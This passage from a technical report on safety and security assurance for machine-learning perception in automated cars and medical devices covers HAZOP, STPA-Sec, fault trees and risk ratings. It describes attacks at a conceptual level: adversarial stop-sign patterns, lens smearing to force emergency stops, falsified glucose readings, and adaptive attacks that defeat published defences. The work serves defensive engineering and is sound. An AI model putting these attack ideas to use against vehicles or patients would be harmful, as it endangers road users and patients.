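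According to guidance from the University of York, the two methods engineers most often use for autonomous driving are HAZOP and STPA, which starts from control commands. The guidance describes the techniques that ISO 26262 suggests, such as brainstorming and checklists, as less effective because automated cars encounter so many different situations.

In software, the items are usually data flows. For the flow from the sign detector to the tracker, a HAZOP might produce these entries:

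| Guide word | Deviation | Accidental cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The object list contains no stop sign | Snow covers the sign | A printed pattern hides the sign from the detector |
| Late | The sign appears only when the car is too close to stop | Low sun | A pattern that works at long range but fails close up |
| Wrong | The list contains a speed limit sign instead | A sign design missing from the training data | A pattern computed for that wrong label |
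| More | The list contains a sign that does not exist | A stop sign in an advertisement | A sign projected onto a wall |

*Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), BSI's code of practice PAS 11281, explains why accidental and hostile causes belong in the same analysis. Security problems typically don't create new hazards, but they change the likelihood of existing ones, and a hazard that engineers had dismissed as incredible can become plausible. In the usual safety model, a cause leads to a hazard and the hazard leads to an accident. The code adds to this model a threat that exploits a vulnerability and compromises the system, so engineers can keep their existing analysis of what happens after the hazard arises.

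Analysts who look for hazards and attack paths together may have to redraw the system boundary. A safety analysis of a car might treat a stop sign as a fixed part of the environment. Once an attacker can put a pattern beside the sign, the area around it and the road authority that maintains the sign become relevant too.

### The TIGARS research vehicle

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, 2020) describes a security-informed HAZOP of the TIGARS project's research vehicle. The vehicle was a modified golf cart with automated obstacle detection and adaptive cruise control, intended as a taxi on private land.

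A security-informed HAZOP normally adds security guide words to the standard set and brings security experts into the team. For the cart, the researchers used standard guide words for data flows and data values, and counted malicious acts as possible causes. They focused on three interfaces that involved machine learning, including those for object detection and fusion.

The analysis assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle. Once the vehicle is on sale, an attacker can buy one, study it and test attacks on it.

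The published extract from the hazard log covers the data flow from the camera. The guide words are "no action", and the deviation is that no image arrives. The team listed two possible causes, a hardware failure and tampering with the lens, and identified the resulting hazard as "spurious safety stopping". A cross-check with the lidar and checks before each test drive already offered some protection. The team also recommended separate diagnostics for a failed camera feed and poor image quality.

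The entry lists a broken part and an attack together, and the same diagnostics may help with both. Those diagnostics would do little against a printed pattern, because the camera feed works and the image is sharp. To find that attack, the team also has to apply the guide words to the network's output.

The HAZOP was the fourth step of a seven-step risk assessment, and the only one the researchers applied to the cart. In later steps, engineers work out specific attack scenarios, rank them by the capabilities they require and the harm they could cause, and review the remaining uncertainties. The analysis of the cart therefore identified credible threats but did not establish which ones an attacker could carry out. The cart did not follow any automotive standard, and the researchers expect production vehicles to have stronger security.

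### Forced emergency stops as a hazard

The cart protects people by stopping, so spurious stopping is an unusual entry in a hazard log. The cart makes an emergency stop when its adaptive cruise control fails, but Bloomfield and colleagues classify the emergency stop function as a hazard if it activates too often. They also point out that an attacker could send false data to the planner to trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as when the vehicle is in the middle of a junction.

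An attack can be much easier if the attacker only wants the car to stop. Smearing dirt on the camera lens may be enough, and it requires no printed pattern or knowledge of the network.

A protective measure can give an attacker the same opportunity. The diagnostic for poor image quality would detect a smeared lens, but if the cart responds with an emergency stop, an attacker can stop it by smearing the lens. Engineers should therefore include each new protective function in the HAZOP and ask what happens if it acts too often or at the wrong time.

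BSI describes a similar conflict for cars that call the emergency services after a crash. A low threshold for calling makes help more likely to arrive, but also makes it easier to flood the services with false calls. Blocking suspicious callers reduces that risk but could reject a genuine call.

The golf cart analysis identifies this hazard by reasoning, and nobody attacked the cart to make it stop. In the collaborative-perception tests described earlier, false position data made a simulated car brake unnecessarily, which provides some experimental support.

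### Unsafe commands in an insulin-dosing system

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts with the commands that control a system. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a theory in which accidents result from inadequate control and can happen even when no part has broken. Analysts draw the system as a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below and receives information back from it. STPA-Sec extends the analysis to hostile causes.

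Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, use a system for managing diabetes as their example. A glucose meter measures the patient's blood sugar, perhaps every five minutes, and sends the readings to a phone app. The app passes them to a machine learning model in the cloud, which predicts the required insulin dose. The dose returns to the phone, which forwards it to an insulin pump or displays it so that the patient can inject the insulin. The five steps of STPA-Sec could look like this:

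1. Identify the unacceptable losses. The patient suffers serious injury or dies.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them. The patient receives too much or too little insulin.
3. Identify the control actions. The model issues a dose, and the pump or the patient delivers it.
4. Determine when a control action is unsafe. A large dose is unsafe when blood sugar is already low, and a missing or late dose is unsafe when it is high.
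5. Set constraints that prevent the unsafe action. The app might accept readings only from a meter whose identity it has verified, and the pump might refuse any dose above a limit set by the doctor.

For each unsafe action, the analyst then asks how an attacker could cause it. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter readings on the Bluetooth link between the meter and the phone, exploit a weakness in the phone or its connection to the cloud, or disturb the meter or the pump with electromagnetic interference.

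Some of these attacks do not involve an error by the model. Suppose the meter measures 5 mmol/L, a normal value, and the attacker changes the reading to 15. Even a perfect model would recommend too much insulin, because it would calculate the dose for a reading of 15. An analysis limited to weaknesses in the model would miss this attack, and adversarial training would not prevent it.

Medical devices also have an integration problem that is less common in cars. A carmaker chooses its cameras, but patients and hospitals often connect medical software to meters, scanners and phones from other manufacturers. Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of 15 devices using machine learning were susceptible to false data, which could have consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They reached that figure by manually reviewing known weaknesses and possible entry points, not by attacking the devices.

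They also examined the summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA before sale. For more than 65% of the devices that use machine learning, the summaries described either no method of security risk assessment or an inadequate one. Some manufacturers may have done more than their public summaries describe.

### Automating the search for attack paths

The SAMD tool automates the part of STPA-Sec that requires the most security expertise. The analyst supplies a description of the device and a diagram of its connections. The tool extracts technologies such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system from the device's documents, then retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries for each technology from a public database of software vulnerabilities. A large language model selects the vulnerabilities that an attacker could use to feed false data to the device. A language model then writes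 an attack scenario in five stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

Hallajiyan and colleagues tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared devices. They checked each selected vulnerability by hand and used two other language models to evaluate the attack scenarios.

| Device | Purpose | Vulnerabilities selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
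| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR v2.3 | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The tool found all 30 technologies named in the documents. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57. The researchers confirmed 36 of these as relevant, a precision of 63.2%. For the insulin app, fewer than half of the selected vulnerabilities were relevant.

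A missed vulnerability can leave a patient exposed, which is more serious than the time an analyst loses to a false alarm. The researchers rechecked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities that the tool had rejected and found none that were relevant. That result is still statistically compatible with about 12 of the 108 being relevant. The tool can also miss vulnerabilities outside the ten most recent entries. This matters for older equipment, such as the retinal camera in Mitra and colleagues' review that came with a Windows 7 computer.

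The reported accuracy of the attack scenarios, 95.3%, weights the five percentages in the table equally, although IDx-DR accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios. The judges accepted about 32 of the 36, or 89%. The tool wrote these scenarios only for vulnerabilities that the researchers had already confirmed. If an analyst had skipped that check, 21 of 57 scenarios would have started from an irrelevant vulnerability.

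The language models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each step was consistent with the device and the vulnerability. A scenario passed only if both accepted every step. They assessed only descriptions of the attacks, which nobody carried out. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios, and since it and o3 both come from OpenAI, they may miss some of the same problems.

In one scenario for IDx-DR, an attacker exploits a weakness in an image viewer on the clinic's network and changes the exposure of retinal images. The DNN then grades the disease wrongly, which leads to a wrong treatment decision. Testing the DNN alone might reveal its sensitivity to exposure, but not how an attacker could reach the images.

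Automation mainly saves time. The researchers estimate that an analyst would need about 5.5 hours to analyze IDx-DR, while the tool took about three minutes. They still recommend that a person do a final review. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably select vulnerabilities more accurately.

SAMD would not find the printed pattern near the stop sign, because a pattern on a wall has no entry in a software vulnerability database. The STPA-Sec method can find it. The control action is the planner's command to brake, and failing to give that command before a stop sign is unsafe. A pattern that hides the sign is one way an attacker could cause that failure.

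### An attack in a fault tree

A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the causes under it must occur, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. The IET, a British engineering institution, includes a fault-tree structure extended to cover cyber security causes in its code of practice on cyber security and safety.

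For a Level 4 car that uses a camera and a map, a simple tree for "the car enters the junction without stopping" has two main branches under an AND gate:

- The map does not show the stop sign.
- The tracker has no record of the sign when the car reaches its braking distance. Any of these causes is enough:
  - The camera delivers no usable image.
  - Snow or a parked lorry hides the sign.
  - The detector misses a visible sign for too long, because of low sun, for example, or because of an attack.

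The attack has its own AND gate with three conditions. The attacker must have a pattern that works on this detector, the attacker must put it up near the sign, and the pattern must keep working over the distances at which the car still has room to stop. Each condition suggests a different countermeasure. For instance, the road authority can remove patterns, and the carmaker can make the detector or the tracker harder to fool.

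Multiplying failure probabilities can understate the risk from an attacker. Suppose natural conditions make the detector miss a sign for too long on one approach in 10,000, and the map lacks one stop sign in 1,000. If these events are independent, both occur on one approach in 10 million. But an attacker can look for a temporary stop sign at roadworks that the map does not yet show. The map has already failed at that junction, so the attacker needs only the pattern that fools the detector, and multiplying by 1 in 1,000 would make the risk look a thousand times too small. BSI warns more generally that engineers can no longer assume that safety barriers are independent when all of them are open to attack.

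The branch for the detector has a deeper problem, because engineers cannot list the main reasons why a DNN misses a visible sign. They can do this for a camera that delivers no image, because they know its parts: the lens, the sensor, the cable and the power supply. Low sun, snow and the printed pattern are known causes of a missed sign, but nobody knows the full set. A grey pattern of only 10 by 10 squares, each with 256 possible shades, can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms. Most are probably harmless, but engineers cannot identify the harmful ones from a parts list or the code.

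If engineers add up the probabilities of the causes they have listed, the total may therefore be too low by an unknown amount. They can instead treat "the detector misses a visible sign" as a single event and measure how often it happens on the road. This works reasonably well for natural conditions, but measurements from past driving are little help in estimating the likelihood of attacks nobody has tried yet.

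HAZOP and STPA-Sec avoid part of this problem because they start from a wrong output or an unsafe command. For example, the deviation "no stop sign in the object list" covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. Engineers can plan a response to the missing sign without a complete list of causes, although they still cannot calculate the probability that the sign will be missing.

### Choosing between the methods

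The German car industry association, in a guide by VDA (2025), lists fault trees, HARA, HAZOP, STPA and TARA as separate methods. They answer different questions, and an engineer may need more than one:

| Method | What it finds best | Expertise it needs | Validation in the cases above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint HARA and TARA | Which weaknesses matter for both safety and security | Vehicle safety, cybersecurity and DNNs | One worked example with ratings by its authors |
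| Security-informed HAZOP | Deviations at each interface, including unwanted protective actions | A mixed team that knows the system's architecture | One research vehicle, preliminary analysis only |
| STPA-Sec | Unsafe commands and attack paths through connected equipment | Knowledge of the control structure, the use of the system and its security | Five medical devices with one automated tool, no attacks carried out |
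| Fault tree with attack steps | Combinations of known causes | Detailed knowledge of each component and how failures depend on one another | The stop-sign tree is only an illustration |

HAZOP or STPA-Sec is the better starting point for the stop-sign car because neither requires a complete list of the network's errors. The engineers can then use a joint HARA and TARA to prioritize the hazards and attack paths, though the likelihood of a deliberate attack is still hard to estimate. Fault trees are most useful for the conventional parts, such as the camera's power supply, and for checking whether the map and the detector could fail together.

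The choice between HAZOP and STPA-Sec is less clear. Bloomfield and colleagues left a comparison of the two for later work, and the golf cart and medical device examples don't include one either. A fair test would give the same vehicle to separate teams, each using one method, and count how many known attacks each team found. It should include attacks the teams had never seen, because experts may otherwise list those they remember.

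## Rating the risk when the cause is a deliberate attacker

HAZOP and STPA-Sec can help engineers identify the printed pattern near the stop sign as a hazard, but someone still has to decide how much effort it deserves compared with snow, low sun and worn signs. For natural causes, engineers rate the risk by how often a failure happens and how much harm it does. This method doesn't work when an attacker chooses when and where the failure happens.

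### Why frequency times severity fails

Let fₛ be the number of times a day that a fleet of cars meets driving situation s, pₛ the chance that a car fails in it, and hₛ the average harm from one failure. The expected daily harm from natural causes is:

expected harm = sum of fₛ × pₛ × hₛ over all situations

A dangerous but rare situation adds little to this sum, because glare and snow affect quiet junctions as well as busy ones. But an attacker can look for a situation where hₛ is high and raise pₛ there. The harm then depends mainly on the worst situation the attacker can reach, so the average over all situations is a poor guide to it.

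Suppose other traffic is crossing on 2% of all approaches to stop signs, but on 40% of approaches to one busy junction. If natural detection errors are unrelated to traffic, about 2% of them send a car into the path of other traffic. If an attacker puts an adversarial pattern on the stop sign at the busy junction, each failure it causes is 20 times as likely to do so. This comparison does not include how many failures the pattern causes.

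Past frequency is also a poor guide, because attackers react to countermeasures. If an adversarial pattern is removed from one sign, the attacker can put up another elsewhere, whereas clearing snow from a sign has no effect on whether snow covers the next one.

### Exposure and attack feasibility

A HARA and a TARA both use ratings instead of a measured frequency, but the ratings describe different things. In a HARA, exposure concerns driving situations. ISO 26262 grades it from E0 (situations engineers consider incredible) through E1 (situations most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (situations that occur on almost every drive).

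Many drivers approach a stop sign with cross traffic on almost every drive, so the exposure is E4. With the worst grades for severity and controllability, this gives ASIL D. But an analyst might define the situation as "approaching a stop sign with an adversarial pattern beside it", which almost no driver has ever encountered. The exposure would then be E1, which gives only ASIL A with the same severity and controllability, or E0, which requires no ASIL.

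ISO 26262 does not allow analysts to describe situations so narrowly that the ASIL drops inappropriately, and including the adversarial pattern in the situation would be a clear case. The pattern is a cause of the failure, and the exposure rating does not cover causes. The rating also does not depend on how many vehicles have the system, because analysts must assume that every vehicle has it.

Attack feasibility in a TARA describes how much effort an attack takes. ISO/SAE 21434 offers several ways to rate it. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and a lower total means a more feasible attack. The table applies sample points from the standard's annex to two imagined attackers, one who develops a pattern and one who downloads and prints it.

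| Factor | Develops the pattern | Prints a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted information: 3 | Public information: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 (medium feasibility) | 1 (high feasibility) |

Publishing the pattern can therefore be enough to raise its feasibility rating in a TARA from medium to high, provided it works on the car being assessed. A badly framed HARA can still rate exposure to the same pattern as E1 (very low probability).

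Ratings can even differ within a TARA. A quicker method in the same annex uses only the *attack vector*, the route an attacker takes. Attacks over a network get the highest feasibility rating, and those that need physical access get the lowest. These categories suit attacks on a car's electronics, where physical access means getting into a particular vehicle. The pattern needs access only to a piece of street, but an analyst who classes it as physical would rate its feasibility as very low.

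This choice could also affect how thoroughly engineers work afterwards. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, explains that the planned Cybersecurity Assurance Levels depend on a threat's impact and attack vector.

The five feasibility factors leave out whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, so an easy attack can still be unlikely. They also leave out how often the attack works and how many vehicles one pattern can affect.

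### One junction, 100 failures a day

Suppose 2,000 vehicles with the same sign-recognition system pass the junction each day, and the pattern makes 5% of them fail to stop. That is 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 failures a day in one place. The 5% is an assumption, and in the tests described earlier, system-level attack success rates ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the attack, the car and its speed.

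For comparison, suppose natural conditions make the same system miss one stop sign in 100,000. A fleet of a million cars that each meet ten stop signs a day would also miss 100 of them a day.

| | Natural error across the fleet | Pattern at one busy junction |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches per day | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Chance of failing to stop | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Failures per day | 100 | 100 |
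| Share of failures with cross traffic | 2% | 40% |
| Failures with cross traffic per day | 2 | 40 |

Without the pattern, about one failure would occur at this junction every 50 days. The pattern raises the failure rate there 5,000-fold but only doubles the fleet average, from 1 to 2 in 100,000. A manufacturer that tracks only the fleet average could mistake the increase for an effect of bad weather.

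The number of failures depends on how similar the cars' networks are. If only a quarter of the 2,000 cars use the vulnerable network and the pattern does not transfer to the others, it falls to 25 a day. A manufacturer that puts one network in all its cars gives an attacker more targets for each pattern, although a single software update can then protect all the cars.

A pattern also keeps working for as long as it stays up, whereas a natural error may need a combination of light, angle and weather that does not recur for months. If each approach is an independent trial with a 5% chance of failure, a commuter who passes the pattern on 20 mornings has a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰).

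But the trials may not be independent. A pattern that fools every car during 72 minutes of evening sun, and none at other times, also has a 5% success rate if traffic is even throughout the day. During that period, it would make one car after another cross the line. An attacker could find out when the pattern works by testing it on a car of the same model, then put it up only at that time of day.

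The total number of failures is the daily number multiplied by the days until someone removes the pattern. If one in 100 failures with cross traffic ends in a collision, the junction will average one collision every two and a half days. Investigators would soon examine the junction, but they might not suspect the pattern. Human drivers still see the sign and stop, so they have no reason to report anything. The manufacturer could find the problem sooner if its cars report when the camera misses a stop sign that is on the map, because 100 reports from one place are easier to notice than 100 scattered across a country.

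### Whether such attacks are realistic

One view is that adversarial inputs need attention only where an adversary is plausible. ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies this view narrowly, allowing engineers to omit some protection if the only possible attackers are also the only possible victims. For road traffic, the usual objection to worrying about adversarial inputs is that simpler sabotage exists. Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove or cover it. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

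Attackers' costs partly support this view. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, define risk as the likelihood that someone will use a given attack in real life. They reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and found eight types of physical attack on perception. They score each type 1, 2/3 or 1/3 for how easy it is to deploy, how inconspicuous it is and how little it costs, then multiply the three scores to get the risk score.

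| Type of attack | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary printed image, such as a photograph of a pedestrian | 1 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.67 |
| Camouflage that covers a whole object | 0.44 |
| 3D object with an adversarial shape | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 |
| Light projection, laser or infrared light, sound | 0.04 each |

Lasers score low partly because the equipment can cost about $10,000 and everyone on the street can see it. The highest-scoring method is a poster of a person, which needs no optimisation and can make a car that relies on cameras stop abruptly. The poster's top score supports the point about simple sabotage, but the adversarial patch comes second.

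The scores are subjective estimates, and a score of 1 does not mean an attack is certain. Chakraborty and Chen say that real values would require a user study. They used only three of the seven factors they identified and left out effectiveness. If a patch scored 1/3 for effectiveness and a 3D object scored 1, the patch's overall score would fall to 0.22, below the object's.

A report from Harvard's Belfer Center takes the opposing view, arguing that adversarial inputs offer attackers something new by turning physical objects into tools for cyberattacks. In its example, a few pieces of tape make a self-driving car classify a stop sign as a green light. Such an attack is harder than the example suggests, since many published sign attacks failed against commercial cars.

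Still, some attackers have a reason to prefer a pattern to stealing the sign. A missing sign also endangers human drivers, so people are likely to notice and report it. A pattern affects only automated cars, perhaps of only one make, and can pass for graffiti. These differences matter to someone who wants to discredit a particular manufacturer or cause failures over several weeks, but not to someone who just wants a crash.

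Attacks through digital displays are easier to deny because they leave nothing at the scene for the police to find. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a 2020 experiment. Researchers hid a road sign in a digital billboard advertisement for a split second, and a production car on autopilot suddenly stopped in the middle of the road.

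The argument from scale is weaker because, although a pattern can affect many cars, remote attacks on software can affect far more. In 2015, researchers remotely took control of a car's steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A well-resourced attacker who wants to reach a whole fleet would probably look for a software vulnerability instead.

The weakness is worth addressing even if no attacker ever appears, because dirt, damage or an advertisement might also stop the network from detecting a sign.

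The sabotage argument can also be a reason to add protection. If people steal stop signs, a car needs another way to know where to stop, such as a map. The same measure helps when an adversarial pattern hides the sign from the car.

### The record outside research

In January 2026, the NIS Cooperation Group reported that no attacks directly targeting the AI on board vehicles had been recorded. It did find real attacks that disabled charging stations, and cloud incidents that mostly involved stolen or accidentally lost data. Attackers are therefore interested in the technology around cars, but none has been documented using an adversarial input to make a car misread the road.

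National experts placed adversarial techniques among the top 14 of the 107 risks they assessed. They rated the impact as critical and the likelihood as medium, the highest combination any risk received. They had no recorded attacks to count, so the likelihood rating can only reflect their judgement that such attacks are plausible.

Surveys of practitioners add a few possible cases. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described attacks on machine learning itself:

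- Three described evasion. Two of these cases concerned autonomous vehicles, in which image recognition errors led to "dangerous path planning", but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately.
- Two described poisoning. In one, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Of the other 19 replies, six described data breaches, four described other security problems such as the theft of computing resources, and nine were too vague to classify. About half of all respondents thought an attack on their AI in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it was likely or very likely.

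The survey cannot be used to estimate how often cars are attacked, because respondents came from many industries, the researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts, and nobody checked the reports. The two vehicle cases show how hard it is to tell an attack from an ordinary error, even for people who work with the system.

Later work found the same lack of information. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of only 32 AI security incidents. Published reports usually omit details about the company and the application, so the attackers' motives often remain unknown. Many of the incidents happened because organisations had not followed established security and privacy practices, which suggests that attackers often have easier options than an adversarial input.

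Many organisations might not notice an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on machine learning. This may have improved since, but the NIS Cooperation Group still expects attacks on a vehicle's AI to be hard to prove or trace to anyone.

An empty record therefore sets only a loose limit on how many attacks have happened. If investigators have a one in ten chance of recognising each attack, independently of the others, and 28 attacks occur, there is about a 5% chance that they would miss all 28. The record is better evidence against frequent attacks with many victims, because a series of collisions at one place would attract attention even if nobody understood the cause at first.

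According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Grosse and co-authors also rated how exposed various driving tasks are to current adversarial attacks and how severe the effects could be. "Exposure" here refers to the attack, whereas in a HARA it refers to the driving situation. Their analysis is qualitative and is not a complete TARA. It can help engineers choose which tasks to examine first, but it does not estimate how often attacks occur.

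### How many attacks would matter

Engineers can partly avoid guessing this frequency by calculating how many attacks would change the overall risk. In the junction example, natural errors across the fleet cause 2 failures a day with cross traffic, or 730 a year. The pattern causes 40 a day, so it would cause 730 in about 18 days. If each pattern stays up for five days, roughly four attacks a year would double the number of dangerous failures.

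Four attacks a year on a fleet of a million cars seems possible, even with none on record, so a manufacturer with these figures should not dismiss the threat. If the system-level success rate were 0.05% instead of 5%, it would take about one attack a day to have the same effect. That would be much harder to sustain unnoticed, and the manufacturer could reasonably give other risks priority. The decision therefore depends heavily on the success rate, which engineers can measure on the complete car before anyone attacks it.

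## What robustness tests and proofs show about safety

Engineers can measure how often a car misses the stop sign when a particular pattern is beside it, but the result applies only to that pattern and the conditions of the test. Broader claims need other evidence, and each kind supports a different claim:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | The network or the car has this weakness under the stated threat model | How often anyone will exploit it |
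| A failed attack | This attack did not work with this much effort | Whether a better attack would work |
| n runs without a failure | The failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, for the attacks and scenes sampled | All other attacks and scenes |
| A robustness proof | No change within a stated limit alters the network's answer for a given image | Larger changes, other images and the rest of the car |
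| A closed-loop proof | The vehicle cannot reach an unsafe state, according to a model of its motion and surroundings | Whether the model matches reality |

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves a weakness because one counterexample refutes a general claim. If a printed pattern hides a stop sign from the detector, then the detector does not find every visible stop sign. A failed attack proves much less, because a longer search or a method better suited to the network might have succeeded.

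A successful attack shows that a defence fails only if the attack stays within the threat model. In 2024, researchers reported an attack that reduced the accuracy of one defended network to almost zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that the attack had accidentally exceeded its limit on pixel changes. In one example, it changed pixel values by about 83 steps on a scale of 255, although the limit was 8. When the attack was kept within the limit, the defence still offered meaningful protection.

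A safety claim also has to match the part of the car that the researchers attacked. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three path-predicting networks in a real Audi Q8 at three junctions. The networks received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. Without an attack, the predicted paths were accurate to within 8 cm. Small changes to the 97 numbers moved the predicted end point by up to about 8 m.

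The predictions never reached the car's controls, and the attacker would need access to data inside the car. The attack applied the same numerical limit to distances, speeds and the markers for whether an object exists, so some of the altered inputs may be physically impossible. The experiment therefore proves that the networks have a weakness, but it does not show that the car would have left its lane.

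### Defences that fell to adapted attacks

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, an ordinary attack has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. An adaptive attacker can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient, then test the altered image on the complete system. The defence has hidden the direction of the attack without removing the weakness, a problem researchers call *obfuscated gradients*.

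Many published defences have failed against adversarial attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. They then examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and defeated all seven.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers of those defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but incompletely. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so developers cannot rely on one standard attack to test a defence. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports a recent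 case of an ineffective defence, which altered the network's output scores to mislead attackers who can only submit images and read the results.

These counts show that a developer's own failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence is robust, even when the developer has tried to adapt the attacks to the defence. Attacks by independent researchers with full knowledge of the defence are a better test. The counts can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail, because researchers probably prefer to attack defences that look breakable.

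Adaptive attacks have so far required expert work, but this may be changing. In early 2025, the best language model agent that Carlini and colleagues tested succeeded against 21% of the real defences in their benchmark. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a safety analysis should not assume that a shortage of experts will limit attacks.

Defences against patches have similar problems. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences, none with a formal guarantee, on 11 pedestrian detectors. Without a defence, patches reduced average precision for pedestrians to 30.74% across the detectors. The best defence raised it to 76.53%, but adaptive attacks bypassed several of the nine.

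A high score against attacks is not enough to show that a defence makes a car safer. One defence, PAD, remained fairly robust against adaptive attacks, but it took about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 30 mph travels about 400 m in that time. It also tended to mistake people for patches in photographs of real scenes, which made the detector's predictions wrong.

### What 3,000 runs without a failure prove

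If each run has the same chance p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure raises that limit to about 0.16%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, engineers would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

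Test runs are often less independent than they look. Suppose a team tests three patterns in 1,000 scenes each and sees no failures. The 0.1% limit on the failure rate applies to those three patterns in similar scenes. But the test samples only three patterns, and no failures in three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% across patterns of that type. The team could have missed a weakness to most of them. Consecutive images taken during a single approach to a sign are even less independent.

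The limit also describes an average over the sampled conditions, but an attacker searches for the worst one. If one in 10,000 randomly generated patterns fools the car, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 random trials will include none of them. An attacker who follows the gradient may find one in a single search.

In a useful test programme, engineers look for the strongest adaptive attack they can find, then run it in many independently chosen combinations of road sign, speed, lighting and traffic. They can use the results to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate for that attack in those conditions. If the developer later retrains the network, the results apply only to the old version.

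### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training builds the attacker's search into the training of the network. The developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ the average, over all training images, of [the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e]

Adversarial training is a *min-max problem* in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Developers can rarely compute the exact maximum, so they approximate it with a fixed number of gradient steps. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

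Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks stronger than those its search finds, because the network learns only from those. It has nevertheless held up well in adaptive tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, protection against one threat model does not carry over to others. For example, a network that resists faint changes to every pixel may still fail when an adversarial patch is in view.

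In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much adversarial training reduced the ordinary accuracy of 186 networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column compares each network with a normally trained one of the same or a similar design.

| Images and permitted change | Networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
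|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length of the change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The most robust network for the first threat model correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked images, in which each pixel value changes by only about 3% of its range. The best normally trained network correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary images. Some of the difference in accuracy on ordinary images comes from the network's design rather than the training method.

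Larger networks and more training data improve robustness, but only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. The original labels for those images may no longer be correct.

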